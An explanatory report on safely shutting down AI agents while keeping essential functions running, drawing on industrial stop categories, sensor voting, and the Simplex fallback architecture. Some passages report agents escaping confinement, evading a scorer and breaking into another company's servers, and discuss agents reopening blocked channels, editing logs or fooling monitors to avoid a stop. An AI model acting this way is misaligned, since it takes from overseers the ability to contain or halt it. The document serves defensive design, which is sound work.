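# Shutting Down AI Systems Safely While Keeping the Functions People Depend On

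## What does it mean to shut an AI system down?

Shutting down an AI system means stopping all or part of its operation, usually because it has begun to do harm or because the people in charge fear that it will. Engineers faced the same problem long before AI, when they had to decide how a lift, a reactor or a train should stop and who could stop it. AI adds a complication because one system can do several jobs at once. People may depend on one of its functions while another is harming them, and a switch that stops the harm may also stop the function they depend on.

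Suppose a hospital runs an AI agent, which is an AI model that a program connects to tools so that its outputs become actions. The agent controls the ventilation of the operating theatres and isolation rooms, orders drugs, and sends email for the wards. The staff discover that it has been emailing patients' records to addresses outside the hospital. A full shutdown ends all operation of an AI system, including its useful functions. It would stop the emails at once, but it would also stop the drug orders, and nothing would adjust the fans that keep an infectious patient's air out of the corridor. A partial shutdown disables some of a system's abilities, permissions or users while the rest keeps working. The staff would close the agent's email account but let it keep controlling the ventilation and ordering drugs. That would end the leak with almost no harm to patients if email was the only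 problem. That is a big assumption, because the model that misused the email account would still be ordering drugs.

### Safe states and ways of failing

Whether a system can be stopped safely depends largely on the condition the stop leaves it in. Engineers use the term "safe state" for a condition in which a system can remain without causing unacceptable harm. A lift at rest with its brakes gripping the rails is in a safe state because the passengers can wait, even if they are stuck, whereas an aircraft in flight cannot quickly reach a safe state.

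In a fail-safe design, a failure puts the system into a safe state, usually by stopping it. Old railway semaphore signals worked this way. A cable pulled the arm upwards to show that the line was clear, and if the cable snapped, gravity dropped the arm to the horizontal position that meant "stop".

This does not help when stopping is itself dangerous. In those cases, engineers build fail-operational systems, which keep an essential function running after a failure. Some aircraft carry three identical copies of a system, along with logic that compares their results. If one copy's result differs from the other two, the system uses the result the two share and the flight continues. After a second failure, the logic can detect that the two remaining copies differ but cannot determine which is right, so the system switches itself off and the pilots take over as the fallback. For an AI system,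 a fallback is the simpler system, older model or human procedure that takes over when the AI stops.

Graceful degradation is a middle course between continuing as normal and stopping completely. The system loses functions in a planned order, starting with the least essential. For example, a building that loses grid power can dim its lights and slow its lifts while the rest of its equipment keeps running.

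The right design depends on the function, and a system with several functions may need several designs. In a fire, an exit lock that fails should release so that people can get out, but a lock that guards confidential files should stay shut. The hospital agent's email should stop at the first sign of trouble, its ventilation should keep running through almost anything, and its drug ordering could probably pause for an hour while a pharmacist used the telephone. The basic case for partial shutdown is that a single off switch would stop all three together.

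### Three ways to stop a machine

"Stop" can mean different things even for a machine with one job. *Stop Categories*, a page from the robot maker Universal Robots' manual, explains the three categories in IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines. A category 0 stop removes power immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to rest in a controlled way and then removes power. A category 2 stop also brings the machine to rest in a controlled way but leaves the power on.

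A robot arm illustrates the difference. According to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, each joint brakes as fast as it can in a category 0 stop, so the arm may swerve off its programmed path. In a category 1 stop, the arm follows the path until it stands still. The firm's robots make an uncontrolled stop when the arm exceeds a safety limit. They also do so when the safety-related parts of the control system develop a fault, since a controlled stop needs a working controller.

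The red emergency button on these robots triggers a category 1 stop. A person who breaks the beam of a light curtain typically triggers a category 2 stop, in which the arm halts and is monitored while its drive power stays on. Universal Robots allows the arm to resume either automatically or after a manual reset. *Stop Category*, by the industrial sensor maker wenglor, however, rules out category 2 for shutdown when there is danger and reserves it for changes of operating mode. The monitoring may reconcile the two positions, since the safety of a stopped motor that still has power depends on whatever keeps it stopped.

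Cutting the power isn't always the cautious choice either. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a technical manual from the US workplace-safety agency, warns that a robot's arm can drop on a worker if a hydraulic line ruptures or leaks and loses pressure. It also says that electric robots can stop faster and more safely than hydraulic or pneumatic ones, so the right way to stop a robot depends on how it is built.

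The standard covers machinery and may not fit software exactly, but its distinctions carry over well enough. The hospital could cut all of the agent's access at once, as in category 0, which might leave a drug order half entered. It could let the agent finish or cancel its open tasks and then cut access, as in category 1. Or it could tell the agent to do nothing while leaving it running and connected, as in category 2, which makes a restart easy but leaves the agent able to act if the instruction fails. The controlled options have a weakness here that they lack in a factory, because an orderly shutdown requires the hospital to rely for a few more minutes on an agent it has stopped trusting.

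### From the escalator to the AI agent

The stop categories describe what happens to the machine, but not who stops it or how that person knows to do so. Perez (2026) argues in *The Law of Stop*, a law paper from Bar-Ilan University, that these matters determine whether a stop works. Perez asks four questions of every technology: what people can technically stop, who has the authority to stop it, what evidence justifies stopping it, and whose knowledge counts. The answers fall into four patterns, or paradigms.

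The escalator is the simplest case. The hazard is visible, anyone present may press the stop button, and pressing it is generally safe, yet people still fail to do it. In February 2026 a man fell at the foot of an escalator at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his shirt tightened round his throat. Riders walked past for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the machine, and the man died ten days later. This was a missed shutdown, meaning that a necessary stop did not happen. The opposite error is a needless shutdown, a stop when there is no danger, and on an escalator an abrupt stop can throw riders off their feet. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its stop buttons because it feared pranks, and ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. Boston's authority ran a publicity campaign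 after the death at Davis. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July 2026, someone pressed the button within about two minutes. That is one case, but it fits Perez's view that a stop requires instructions and habits as well as a button.

A process plant is harder to shut down safely because an abrupt stop can cause an accident. A refinery or chemical reactor holds material under pressure, at high temperature or in the middle of a reaction, and a sudden loss of power may let it escape. Operators therefore follow written procedures to shut the plant down in a set order, and an automatic system of sensors, logic and valves takes the process to a defined safe state when a measurement crosses a threshold. The EU's AI Act also calls for a halt "in a safe state", though Perez observes that it does not settle what counts as one. Plant operators also have to interpret instruments to recognize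 danger, whereas a bystander can see a trapped rider. At DuPont's La Porte plant in Texas in 2014, alarms showed high pressure, but operators attributed it to a familiar problem with condensate, and a toxic release killed four workers. Attackers can also target the shutdown system. In 2017, investigators found malware, later named Triton, in a petrochemical plant that press reports placed in Saudi Arabia. It was designed to reprogram the safety controllers and was discovered only because it accidentally shut the plant down.

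On a railway, the difficulty is coordination, because a train that stops on the line is an obstacle for the train behind it. The Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book required the rear guard of a stopped train to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, unless he reached a signal box first, and clip small explosive charges to the rail. A driver who ran over one had to stop, then go on cautiously and treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal. The railway thus built a fail-safe into its rules for people as well as into its equipment. Modern passenger alarms show how a stop can work as its designers intended and still go wrong. On current trains, an alarm pulled between stations alerts the driver instead of applying the brakes, and the driver may carry on to the next platform, where passengers can get off safely. At Holland Park on the London Underground in 2013, passengers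 in a smoke-filled carriage pulled the alarm, saw little or no response, and about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track.

Agentic AI, the last of the paradigms, combines these difficulties. An agent's activity runs across models, tools, cloud services and the organisations that use them. The developer, the deploying organisation and the infrastructure operator can each stop part of this activity, but according to Perez none of them can stop all of it. Stopping one part may leave others running, and it does not retract what the agent has already sent.

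Perez adds that, unlike a train or a reactor, a sufficiently capable agent can work out how its operators plan to confine it or switch it off, and then act to prevent them. The main real-world example is from July 2026, when about 1,200 agents in an internal cybersecurity test at OpenAI, which the company had meant to keep isolated from one another, found a way to communicate and reached the open internet. Some 700 of them broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and ended the break-in without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI took four days to establish that its own agents were responsible. The incident is good evidence that agents can get around a mechanism meant to contain them. It is weaker evidence about shutdown, because the agents evaded their confinement and an automated scorer, but the account does not describe them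 defying an order to shut down. The incident also shows that the power to stop agents can be spread across organizations, since Hugging Face ended the attack while controlling only the machines under attack.

Agents may also stop too readily. In a case Perez takes from the security literature, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. An escalator can safely stop for anyone who presses the button, but it would be dangerous for an agent that runs a hospital's ventilation to do the same.

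Perez had two language models from different laboratories classify some 1,400 incidents from a public database of harmful AI incidents, and found that nobody had stopped the system in roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 that passed screening. Where a stop had been possible but did not happen, the missing element for informational, economic and societal harms was mostly legal or institutional. For physical harms and for agentic systems, it was mostly the technical capacity to stop. The true share of missed shutdowns could be lower than the overall figure, because a database of harmful incidents will tend to leave out cases where somebody stopped a system early and little happened.

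### The model and the program

"The AI" in the hospital example consists of a model, which produces text, and a program that runs the model, reads the text and carries out the actions it describes. Perez points out that when someone asks a model to send an email, the model only produces a request to send it. The email goes out only if the program that has access to the mail account executes the request. Likewise, output in which a model resists its own shutdown has no effect until a program acts on it.

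The program is ordinary software, so ordinary measures stop it whatever the model writes. The hospital can revoke the program's credentials (the passwords and digital keys that let it use an account), close the account, or cut the connection. In a real deployment, "the program" is usually several pieces of software, including the one that drives the model, the connectors through which it calls its tools, and the services at the other end, so an agent can be halted at several places.

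Suppose the hospital revokes the model's mail credentials. The model may keep writing emails full of patients' records, but it can't send them. The staff can block the emails without understanding why the model wrote them, which is a great practical advantage. But this also means they haven't fixed whatever led the model to misuse email, and it is still present when the model writes drug orders.

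### What a safe partial shutdown requires

A partial shutdown therefore seems to need four things. The list is this report's own synthesis of the cases above and does not come from Perez or any standard.

1. Someone can identify the dangerous part.
2. The operator can separate that part from the rest.
3. What remains cannot restore it.
4. What remains still works.

Identification is harder than it sounds in the hospital, because the emails that the staff have seen are only a symptom. If an outsider planted a malicious instruction in a message that the agent read, closing the mailbox may also remove the cause. If the fault lies in the model, it appeared first in email but could affect the ventilation too. In other cases there may be no striking symptom. Perez describes an assistant that drifts beyond its task one reasonable step at a time, so that no single step warrants a stop. Such drift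 is at least partly detectable. Dhodapkar and Pishori built a monitor that caught 94.7 per cent of violations, on average 3.7 steps in advance.

The need for separation became clear in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two most capable Claude models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic disputed the order. It had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, turning a partial shutdown into a full one. Access returned in stages, ending with the worldwide redeployment of Fable 5 on July 1, after Anthropic had trained a classifier (a separate model that judges whether a request or answer falls in a forbidden class) to block the safeguard bypass that had prompted the order.

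Restoration is the condition that a hurried operator is most likely to overlook. An agent that has lost its mail account but keeps administrative rights on the hospital's computers could open a new account. It could also send the same records to the supplier by copying them into the comments field of a drug order. An agent could take either step without any wish to rebel, simply because it is still trying to finish a task and has a way to do so. Tasks that it scheduled before the stop can have the same effect hours later. Perez concludes that a stop must rely on controls that the agent cannot alter, disable or circumvent. This is hard to achieve in a partial shutdown because the agent is still running and still has some of its tools.

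The surviving functions may also depend on the part being switched off. At Nantes, Quebec, in July 2013, an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope for the night. He had set too few hand brakes to hold it, so it also relied on air brakes, which a running locomotive kept supplied. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, following the railway's instructions. Nobody had noticed that the locomotive was also keeping the train in place. The air pressure leaked away, the train rolled down into the town of Lac-Mégantic, and the derailment and fire killed forty-seven people. A hospital could make the same mistake on a smaller scale if its pharmacy confirms every drug order by email, because closing the mail account would also stop the drugs. Hospital staff should discover that dependence in a drill, before a real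 shutdown.

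## How do engineers weigh a missed shutdown against a needless one?

The locomotive at Lac-Mégantic shut down just as the firefighters intended, and the train ran away because of it. Safety engineers would call the shutdown reliable but unsafe. Reliability is the probability that a part does what its designers specified. Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm, which depends on how all the parts and the people around them act together. A perfectly reliable part can contribute to a disaster if its designers specified the wrong behavior for the situation.

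Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has long argued for distinguishing reliability from safety. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) point out that employees can make an operation less safe by doing their jobs very reliably in pursuit of output. Extra safety equipment can also cause accidents. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added to the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan as a safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

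Drawing on Leveson's earlier textbook, Dulac and colleagues rank protection systems and spare components among the least effective and most expensive ways to make something safe. They prefer to remove the hazard, simplify the design or loosen the links between its parts, as air traffic control does by dividing the sky into sectors. The hospital from the previous section could follow that advice by giving email and drug ordering to different agents, so that shutting one down would hardly affect the other. Some hazards will remain, so the hospital still needs a way to stop an agent. That mechanism can miss a necessary shutdown or cause a needless one.

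### Why a more sensitive shutdown causes more needless stops

*Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) gives the example of a pipeline with two shutoff valves, one behind the other. Either valve can stop the flow in an emergency, so the pipeline can still be shut off if one sticks open. But either valve can also close by mistake and stop the flow for no reason. Adding the second valve makes a missed shutdown much less likely and a needless one about twice as likely.

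Lowering the alarm threshold involves a similar trade-off. A system that shuts the pipeline at 45 bar instead of 48 leaves a wider margin before the pipe bursts, but it also reacts to more harmless fluctuations. Fail-safe design also adds needless stops. *Spurious activation analysis of safety-instrumented systems* describes them as a side effect of designing a system to shut the process down whenever the system loses power or certain components fail.

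Needless shutdowns cost money and, according to Ye, also reduce safety in two ways. Operators who have seen many false trips stop trusting the system and may bypass it, sometimes permanently, so needless shutdowns eventually lead to missed ones. Every restart also gives people another chance to make a mistake. Standards differ on how much this matters. Lundteigen and Rausand write in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips* that IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, counts a needless activation as a safe failure because it leaves the equipment in a safe state. IEC 61511, which covers the process industries, requires designers to estimate and account for the rate of needless activations, but doesn't specify how. ISO/TR 12489, for the petroleum industry, calls for a balance between safety and production.

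### When the stop is the hazard

The term "safe failure" is misleading for a process plant, because a needless shutdown carries its own risks. A safety digest from the CSB, the US agency that investigates chemical accidents, cites a 2010 refinery study that found half of process safety incidents happened during startups, shutdowns and other infrequent events. Plants spend little time in these phases, so an hour of them must be far more dangerous than an hour of normal operation. A needless shutdown puts the plant through two of these phases, the shutdown itself and the startup that follows.

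Even closing a valve can be dangerous. The CSB found that operators at a Valero plant were closing a valve rated for 275 pounds per square inch, although closing it would expose it to about 2,100. The valve failed when it was about 90 per cent closed, and some 49,000 pounds of hydrogen and hydrocarbons escaped and exploded.

An emergency shutdown can release pollutants that a plant is supposed to contain, even when nothing explodes. Environmental groups tallied the notices that industrial plants filed during the Texas freeze of February 2021 and found that the plants had released 3.5 million pounds of additional pollution, nearly as much as during Hurricane Laura the summer before. Many plants had shut down ahead of the storm, but emergency shutdowns still caused a significant amount of the pollution, according to the Texas Tribune's *Texas plants released nearly as much pollution during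 winter storm* (2021).

A partial shutdown isn't always less harmful than a full one. In February 2015, ExxonMobil had put the gasoline-making unit of its refinery in Torrance, California, into a standby mode called Safe Park while workers prepared for maintenance. The CSB's *ExxonMobil Torrance Refinery Electrostatic Precipitator Explosion* (2017) found that the company had never set safe operating limits for this mode or decided what conditions would require a full shutdown. Steam was supposed to hold back the hydrocarbons, but its pressure had dropped too low. The hydrocarbons flowed backwards into a pollution-control device that was still on and producing sparks, and exploded. Debris nearly hit tanks containing hydrofluoric acid, which is highly toxic. The refinery ran at limited capacity for more than a year, which the CSB (2017) estimated cost California's drivers $2.4 billion.

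A full shutdown can go wrong in the same way if nobody monitors what is left inside the equipment. At First Chemical's plant in Pascagoula, Mississippi, operators shut down a distillation column and believed it was isolated. According to the CSB, steam leaking through the valves kept heating the 1,200 gallons of chemical still inside, and after five weeks the column exploded and injured three workers.

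### Counting both kinds of error

Engineers can reduce both errors at once by using several sensors and choosing how many must agree before the plant stops. They call this voting. In a "1 out of 2" (1oo2) arrangement, either of two sensors can stop the plant. In a 2oo3 arrangement, any two of three must agree.

Suppose a pressure sensor can fail in two ways. It can fail silently, so that it would miss a real danger, and only the yearly test reveals the fault. Call the rate of these failures λ and set it at 0.02 a year, or once in fifty years. The time between tests, T, is one year. The sensor can also raise a false alarm, at a rate s of 0.1 a year, and technicians then notice and repair it within a day, which makes the repair time r equal to 1/365 of a year. The standard approximations, for sensors that fail independently, give these results:

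| Sensors that must call for a stop | Chance of missing a shutdown when one is needed | Needless shutdowns per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | λT/2 = 0.01 | s = 0.1 |
| 1 of 2 | (λT)²/3 = 0.00013 | 2s = 0.2 |
| 2 of 2 | λT = 0.02 | 2s²r = 0.000055 |
| 2 of 3 | (λT)² = 0.0004 | 6s²r = 0.00016 |

A single sensor can fail silently at any time between yearly tests, so a failure lasts half a year on average before someone finds it, and the chance that the sensor is broken when needed is 0.02 times one half, or 0.01. With two sensors, either of which can stop the plant, a shutdown is missed only if both are broken. Averaged over the year, the chance of this is 0.00013. That is slightly higher than 0.01 squared, or 0.0001, because technicians test both sensors on the same day, so both are most likely to be broken just before the next test.

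If both sensors must agree, a single silent failure is enough to cause a missed shutdown, so the chance of a miss doubles to 0.02. Needless shutdowns almost disappear, because one sensor has to raise a false alarm, which happens at a rate of 2s, and the other has to do the same within the day it takes to repair the first. Requiring two out of three sensors to agree is a popular compromise because it misses 25 times fewer shutdowns than a single sensor and causes about 600 times fewer needless ones.

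Ye's general formulas reproduce every entry in the table when the sensors share no faults. They hold only when λT is much smaller than 1, as it is here. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) gives fuller formulas for missed shutdowns, which also include repair time and the faults that sensors detect in themselves. Without those two additions, the fuller formulas reduce to the ones above.

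The figures for needless shutdowns are less certain. PTQ's *Q2 2024 Issue* (2024), from a refining trade magazine, has the same four values for missed shutdowns but calculates needless ones using the time between tests instead of the repair time. With the inputs above, its formulas give 0.0087 a year for 2oo2 and 0.024 for 2oo3, roughly 150 times the values in the table. The results differ because the two methods assume different lengths of time that a faulty sensor stays in service. A sensor stuck in alarm may go unnoticed for months, until a second false alarm triggers a shutdown. The issue includes a warning not to use its equations for real calculations. Voting prevents needless shutdowns only if somebody follows up the alarms that were outvoted.

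### Faults that sensors share

The formulas so far assume that sensors fail independently. Real sensors may all freeze on the same night, or all drift because the same technician calibrated them wrongly, which engineers call common-cause failure. The usual model attributes a fraction β of each sensor's failures to causes that make all the sensors fail together. For 1oo2 and 2oo3, engineers replace λ with (1 − β)λ in the formula for missed shutdowns and then add βλT/2. For 2oo2 and 2oo3, they replace s with (1 − β)s in the formula for the rate of needless shutdowns and then add βs.

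If β is 10 per cent, a value chosen for illustration, the chance that a 1oo2 system misses a shutdown rises from 0.00013 to 0.0011, more than eight times as much. For 2oo3 it rises from 0.0004 to 0.0013, and needless shutdowns rise about sixtyfold, from 0.00016 to 0.010 a year. Shared faults limit the improvement over a single sensor to a factor of about 1/β, or ten here, however many identical sensors the plant installs. Adding a third sensor to the 1oo2 system, so that any one of the three can stop the plant, would cut the chance of a missed shutdown from 0.00013 to 0.000002 if failures were independent. With shared faults, it cuts the chance only from 0.0011 to 0.0010. The money would be better spent on a different type of sensor that is less likely to fail for the same reason.

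Comparing the arrangements requires measuring the harm from both errors on the same scale. Suppose a real danger arises once in ten years, a missed shutdown does 100 units of harm, and a needless one does 1. With β still at 10 per cent, the expected harm per year is 0.20 for a single sensor, 0.21 for either 1oo2 or 2oo2, and 0.023 for 2oo3. The two-sensor arrangements bring no overall gain because each reduces one error but increases the other. 1oo2 becomes a better choice than 2oo3 when a missed shutdown does about 9,000 times as much harm as a needless one, which is plausible for a toxic release near a town.

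These results look more precise than they are, because someone has to estimate β and both failure rates. The 61508 Association's *Fault Tolerant Systems* (2023) warns against relying too much on unrealistic assumptions and asks operators to revise their calculations as they learn how the equipment performs.

### When is a stop worth its cost?

Voting determines how dependable an alarm is, but someone still has to decide how strong a warning justifies a stop. The choice depends on the probability of harm if the system keeps running, p. Suppose that the harm would cost 100, that a full shutdown costs 1 and averts all of it, and that a partial shutdown costs 0.1 and averts 80 of the 100. These numbers are invented. The expected costs are then:

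- keep running: 100p
- partial shutdown: 0.1 + 20p
- full shutdown: 1

A partial shutdown is better than carrying on when 0.1 + 20p is less than 100p, which means p is above 0.1/80, or 0.00125. A full shutdown is better than a partial one when 1 is less than 0.1 + 20p, which means p is above 0.9/20, or 0.045. The partial shutdown is therefore the best choice when p is between 0.00125 and 0.045.

An operator with only an off switch would use it whenever p exceeded 0.01. With a partial shutdown also available, the operator can act on warnings below 0.01 that wouldn't justify a full shutdown, and can keep part of the service running when p is between 0.01 and 0.045. When p is exactly 0.01, carrying on and shutting down fully both have an expected loss of 1, while a partial shutdown has an expected loss of 0.3.

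By the same algebra, a partial shutdown can be the best choice at some probability only if its share of the harm averted is larger than its share of the cost of a full shutdown. In the example, it averts 80 per cent of the harm for 10 per cent of the cost, so it easily meets this condition. But engineers may badly overestimate the share averted when they don't know the cause. If the hospital's agent has a fault that affects its drug orders as well as its emails, closing the mailbox might avert only 40 per cent of the harm. The range of probabilities in which the partial shutdown is best then shrinks to between 0.0025 and 0.015.

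The expected loss from a full shutdown needs the same scrutiny. If stopping a plant carries a 1 per cent chance of causing the harm it is meant to prevent, the expected loss doubles from 1 to 2, and the upper threshold rises from 0.045 to 0.095. Stopping the ventilation in an operating theatre can also cause the harm it is meant to prevent.

This calculation assumes that someone can estimate p. That is reasonable for a pressure vessel with decades of records, but if an AI agent has just done something nobody has seen before, two competent people could easily give estimates a hundred times apart. The original range spans a factor of 36, so an operator who guesses 0.0075 could be wrong by a factor of six in either direction and still choose correctly. A hundredfold error would be too much. The operator could instead start from the threshold and ask whether there is any good reason to believe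 that p is below 0.045. If there isn't, the case for a full shutdown is strong, provided that the full shutdown is itself safe.

Engineers also can't determine how many hours of lost service are equivalent to a death. Dulac and colleagues accept that judgements about acceptable risk are partly moral and political, and that engineers can inform these judgements but can't settle them.

### When someone attacks the shutdown system

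The voting formulas assume that failures happen at random. An attacker can instead disable the shutdown system first and then create the danger, so a 0.0004 chance of failure, averaged over the year, doesn't apply during an attack. Voting among sensors does little to help. In a typical system that Ye describes, three pressure sensors and two shutoff valves all depend on one controller. If malware alters that controller, the plant will not stop even if the sensors and valves work correctly.

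Triton, the 2017 malware from the previous section, targeted that controller. Perez cites a report by the security firm FireEye that traces the accidental shutdown to the safety controllers entering a failed safe state. If the malware had worked properly, the plant could have kept running with no sign that its last automatic defence was gone. In 2020 the US Treasury sanctioned a Russian government research institute that it linked to the malware, though Perez notes that no court has ruled on the attribution.

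Fail-safe design turned the attackers' mistake into a needless shutdown, which exposed them. An unexplained shutdown is therefore worth investigating, even though operators who see many of them will be tempted to bypass the system. But a system that stops at the slightest fault also gives an attacker an easy way to halt the plant. Defences of different kinds protect better, because malware can't reprogram a spring-loaded relief valve. Perez describes plants as having several layers, with relief valves and physical containment behind the automatic shutdown.

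### From pressure sensors to AI monitors

The hospital could set up a monitor, a program (often another AI model) that checks each of its agent's actions and raises an alarm if one looks dangerous. The trade-off between missed and needless shutdowns applies fully to the monitor. The stopping threshold also applies once the hospital has converted an alarm into a probability.

Suppose that 1 in 10,000 of the agent's actions is harmful, and that the monitor flags 99 per cent of harmful actions and 1 per cent of harmless ones. In a million actions, it would flag 99 harmful ones and 9,999 harmless ones, so a flagged action has about a 1 per cent chance of being harmful. With the invented costs above, this justifies a partial shutdown, such as suspending the agent's email while someone looks at the message. If a second, independent monitor with the same error rates flags the same action, the probability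 of harm rises to about one half, which justifies a full shutdown.

That second step depends on the monitors being independent, and AI monitors may be only slightly independent. Developers often train models on overlapping data and sometimes use one model to train another. If the second monitor is nearly a copy of the first, its agreement adds almost no information and the probability stays near 1 per cent. The hospital would then shut everything down on evidence that justified only a partial stop. A lack of independence also makes missed alarms more likely. Two independent monitors that each miss 1 harmful action in 100 would together miss 1 in 10,000. If the second misses half of what the first misses, together they miss 1 in 200, or fifty times as many.

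Failure rates are also much harder to know for AI monitors than for industrial sensors. Industry databases hold failure records for types of pressure sensor, and a technician can check a sensor by applying a known pressure. Tests of an AI monitor cover only the dangerous actions that the testers thought of, so even a carefully measured error rate may not hold for a new kind of attack. An update to the agent can change the rate suddenly. Unlike a random sensor fault, a gap in a monitor is there every time, so anyone who finds a wording that gets past the monitor can reuse it until somebody notices.

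Unlike the pressure in a pipe, an AI system may also change its behaviour because it is being monitored. Perez warns that it may corrupt the evidence used to decide whether to stop it. An agent that can edit its own logs, or write messages that a monitor reads as instructions, could cause a missed shutdown without touching the off switch. In the voting formulas, β could be close to 1 even for monitors from different developers if they all read the same altered log.

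Adding a different kind of check is therefore likely to help more than adding another monitor of the same kind. For example, the hospital could block all email from the agent to addresses outside an approved list. This rule would sometimes hold up a legitimate message to a new supplier, but it doesn't share a language model's blind spots, and staff can test it by sending one email.

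## Can a simpler controller take over when the AI is cut off?

Holding back an email usually causes no more than a delay, but the ventilation has to keep running after the hospital staff cut the agent off, so something else must drive the fans. Control engineers have a well-tested way to do this. They pair the capable controller with a much simpler one and never let the system get into a state the simpler one couldn't handle.

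### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates it to the 1990s, and the computer scientist Lui Sha made the general case for it in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (2001). In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the idea with a sorting example. Suppose a programmer can prove that a slow sorting program is correct but can't prove it for a much faster one. The fast program is allowed only to reorder the items in a list, and a short verified program checks that the result is in order. If the fast program gets the order wrong or takes too long, the slow one sorts the list instead, so the combined system always sorts correctly.

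This works because checking that a list is in order is much easier than sorting it. Vehicles and chemical plants rarely allow such a check, since it may be impossible to tell whether a single steering command is correct. Simplex therefore judges a command by the state it would leave the system in. In every cycle, which may last a fraction of a second, the following happens:

1. The capable controller proposes a command. This controller can be a neural network, a person or anything else that nobody has been able to verify.
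2. A monitor works out what state the system would reach if it carried out the command.
3. If the fallback, a simple and verified controller, could still recover from that state, the monitor lets the command through, even if it is a poor one.
4. Otherwise the monitor discards the command and gives control to the fallback.

The recovery region is the set of states from which the fallback can always recover. It is smaller than the set of states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car travelling at 100 miles per hour, two feet from a wall, which hasn't hit anything yet but can't brake in time.

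Let x be the present state, u the proposed command, f(x, u) the state one cycle later and R the recovery region. The system carries out u if f(x, u) lies in R, and otherwise hands over to the simpler controller. When the monitor can't predict a command's effect, a common solution is to shrink R by the furthest the state could move in one cycle and hand over as soon as the system leaves the smaller region, as *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes.

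The system starts inside R, every command the monitor allows leaves it there, and the fallback keeps it there after taking control. The system therefore never reaches a forbidden state, provided that R contains none and the system can't pass through one within a cycle. This guarantee doesn't depend on how the capable controller works.

Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a practical example. Its normal flight controller is complex and performs well over a wide range of conditions. Its secondary controller uses the older 747's control laws, which had been in use for more than 25 years. The normal controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within the limits that the secondary one can handle.

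### A braking example

Suppose a car is travelling towards a stationary obstacle at v = 20 m/s, or 72 km/h. An AI controls its speed and can accelerate at up to a = 2 m/s². The monitor checks the car every T = 0.1 s. The fallback can only brake, at b = 6 m/s², so it needs v²/2b metres to stop the car. The recovery region therefore contains every state in which the obstacle is at least that far away.

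The monitor has to allow for one more cycle in which the AI does the worst thing it can, which is to accelerate. During that cycle the car covers vT + aT²/2 = 2.01 m and reaches a speed of v + aT = 20.2 m/s. It then needs 20.2²/12 = 34.0 m to stop. The fallback must take over at the sum of the two distances:

d = vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/2b = 36.0 m

If the fallback can brake at only 3 m/s², the stopping distance doubles to 68.0 m and the fallback must take over at 70.0 m. A slow monitor also brings the handover forward, because the AI has longer to make matters worse between checks:

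| | Check every 0.1 s | Check every second |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback brakes at 6 m/s² | 36 m | 61 m |
| Fallback brakes at 3 m/s² | 70 m | 102 m |

A weaker fallback therefore restricts the AI more. In fog that hides obstacles until they are 50 m away, the AI could drive at up to about 85 km/h with the stronger brakes but only about 61 km/h with the weaker ones. Improving the brakes would make the AI more useful even if the AI itself stayed the same.

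The result also depends on b being right. Suppose the engineers assume 6 m/s², but the road is icy and the car can brake at only 3 m/s². The monitor hands over at 36 m, as designed, and in the worst case the car still hits the obstacle at 14 m/s, or about 51 km/h. The engineers could prevent this by assuming icy roads all year, but then the fallback would take over at 70 m on dry roads too.

### What the guarantee depends on

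Run-time assurance systems check a controller's commands during operation and override the unsafe ones. In their survey, Hobbs and colleagues say the main attraction is that engineers can verify the monitor and the fallback instead of proving that the AI itself is safe enough. Commercial aircraft manufacturers must address any dangerous failure more likely than about one in a billion flight hours. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so test flights alone couldn't establish such a rate for a neural network. Verifying the monitor and the fallback gets no harder as the AI grows more complex, and engineers needn't repeat the work when someone updates the AI. Hobbs and colleagues still think engineers need some confidence in the main controller, which run-time assurance supplements but doesn't replace.

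Engineers can calculate the recovery region in advance, as in the braking formula, or have the monitor simulate the fallback's manoeuvre in every cycle. For complicated systems, calculating the region in advance either takes too much computation or produces a region so small that the fallback takes over far too early. Simulation handles changing surroundings better, but its predictions become less accurate the further ahead they reach.

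A simulation also has to end in a safe state. A car can stop, a fixed-wing aircraft can circle, and a spacecraft can enter a safe orbit. A robotaxi's safe state, called the minimal risk condition, is usually a stop in or beside the road.

The monitor and fallback must also keep working. Sha lists three properties to verify: faults in the capable controller can't corrupt them, they run on time, and the fallback works correctly despite the faults that the design allows for. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) explains that the guarantee can be lost if the underlying operating system crashes and stops the monitor or fallback. Giving an AI agent administrative rights on the computer that runs its monitor would violate the first of Sha's properties from the start.

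### Fighter jets that pull themselves up

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in an F-16 over Arizona during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. As Hobbs and colleagues recount, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. This fallback used a single manoeuvre to take over from an unverified controller, who here was a person.

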